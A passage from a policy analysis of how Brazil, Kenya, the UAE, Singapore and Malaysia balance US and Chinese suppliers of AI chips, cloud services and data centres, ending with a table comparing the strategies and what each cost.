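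Chips are now Brazil's weak point. The November 2026 licence rule favours American-owned companies, so Amazon could expand its cloud region in São Paulo more easily than Serpro could expand a state data centre, the arrangement with the least foreign control. To expand one, Brazil would have to apply to Washington for a licence or try Huawei's chips.

Brazil has some bargaining power over this. Lu and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, say that Brazil has steadily strengthened its technological ties with China and that large countries tend to hedge. They argue that if Washington refused to accept any Chinese technology in partner countries, it might be limited to small partners such as Costa Rica or Uruguay. Their advice is for US officials, but November's rule suggests that these officials give more weight to keeping chips out of Chinese hands.

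### Kenya: weak bargaining power

Kenya's government depends on Huawei for basic infrastructure. Huawei built the state data centre at Konza, a planned technology city south of Nairobi, under a Chinese-financed 2019 agreement worth about $170 million. It also built much of the national fibre network that links government offices. For a police surveillance system that Safaricom, the country's largest telecom company, began installing in 2014, Huawei supplied cameras and communications.

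The American alternative came through G42, an Abu Dhabi company. In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion programme centred on a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, which G42 and its partners would build to run Microsoft's cloud. The data centre would start at 100 megawatts and could grow to 1 gigawatt. At full size it would need more than two-fifths of Kenya's peak electricity demand of about 2.4 gigawatts, so the 1-gigawatt figure is best read as an ambition.

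If the centre opens, a Kenyan ministry could use an American cloud in an Emirati-built data centre and connect to it over Huawei's fibre. G42's terms with Washington would presumably affect how the centre operates, although Kenya took no part in negotiating them. A second supplier would still give the government some choice, but the new centre would back up Konza only if ministries had working copies of their systems in both.

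Price and finance, however, favour Chinese suppliers. Lu and Winter-Levy report estimates that Chinese digital products cost up to 30 or 40 per cent less than competing offers, and say that Chinese state banks lend with few explicit conditions and accept more risk. They say Kenya lacks the capital to build its own AI systems. They advise Washington to offer countries like Kenya data centres linked to public services, and to ask in return that they align on export controls and remove Chinese network equipment from sensitive systems. For Kenya that could mean replacing working infrastructure it is still paying for, so the offer would have to cover the cost of removal as well as the new equipment.

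In 2023 Reuters reported that Chinese hackers had spent years breaking into Kenyan ministries, apparently to learn how the government planned to repay its debts to Beijing. China denied it. One intrusion reportedly began when an employee opened an infected document, so the report is not evidence against Huawei's equipment. It does suggest that a creditor may want to read a debtor government's files, regardless of who built the network.

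The United States put pressure on Kenya through health aid. In December 2025 Kenya signed a five-year agreement under which Washington would provide $1.6 billion for health programmes, with terms on sharing health data. Critics feared that identifiable patient records could leave the country. Within days Kenya's High Court suspended the data-sharing part while it considered a challenge. The court could slow the transfer because the terms were public enough to contest, unlike those of most of Kenya's infrastructure contracts with Huawei.

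Kenya also has a security relationship with the United States to protect. The US named it a major non-NATO ally in 2024, but in 2025 Senator Jim Risch proposed reviewing that status, citing Kenya's ties with China among other reasons. Such a review could matter more to the Kenyan government than any single cloud contract.

According to IT-Online, the BCG Institute, part of the Boston Consulting Group, advises African governments not to choose between the two powers too early. It recommends fallback options, systems whose layers can be replaced separately, and a mix of providers. Replaceable layers are the most useful part of this advice for Kenya, because they cost little if an agency writes them into the contract at the start. A mix of providers is harder to recommend because, without money for duplicate components, a service can end up depending on both countries, and either could then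 stop it.

### What each strategy secured and cost

| Strategy | What it secured | What it cost | Not yet tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a side (UAE) | Licences for tens of thousands of advanced chips | US conditions on security, staff and investment; Chinese equipment at G42 | A dispute between Abu Dhabi and Washington |
| Splitting by layer (Singapore) | Local copies of models with American and Chinese bases | Repeated training and testing; still needs US chips and clouds | Running ministries on the local models in an emergency |
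| Splitting by data (Brazil) | State operation of sensitive systems | Duplicate networks and platforms; harder access to chips | A US order against a supplier, or sanctions on Serpro or Dataprev |
| Keeping the choice open (Malaysia) | Offers from both sides and a delayed decision | US suspicion; uncertainty for a large industry | An actual purchase of Ascend chips |
| Taking what is offered (Kenya) | Affordable infrastructure sooner | Debt, lock-in and little say over terms | Losing Huawei's support or Chinese finance |

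The UAE has the clearest gain, but other countries would struggle to copy it because they lack the UAE's combination of cheap energy, capital to invest in the United States and a company that Washington could hold responsible. Kenya, for example, could not finance data centres in America even if it removed every Huawei router. G42 has already given up its Chinese suppliers, so Abu Dhabi has less to offer if Washington asks for more, although it could still offer to remove the Huawei equipment from its mobile networks.

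Malaysia's record is harder to interpret. Its openness to Huawei may have brought a better American offer, since Washington began to press for a second tender only when the Ascend plan looked serious. But no contract has followed, and the tariff proposal and the chip rules both came in November, less than three months after the report. The evidence does not show that Huawei prompted those measures. The stated reasons were trade practices and the diversion of Nvidia chips, and the same licence rule covered Singapore and Thailand, which had no known plans to buy Ascend chips. Malaysia might have faced the same restrictions even if its deputy minister had never made her speech.

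Singapore and Brazil have paid for their own staff and systems, which keep some value whichever power applies pressure. Brazil protects its data better, while Singapore is better protected against losing access to a model. Neither strategy solves the shortage of alternative chips. Holding spare machines and buying replacements early would protect a country better against that shortage than signing another memorandum.

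The June 2026 order was a limited test for all five countries because it affected only AI models and lasted only eighteen days. None is publicly known to have lost an essential public service, but this is weak evidence that they were prepared. Anthropic's older models and other American companies' services kept working, so even a ministry with no backup could have kept operating. A longer interruption of a main cloud provider would be a much better test, and none of the five governments has experienced one.
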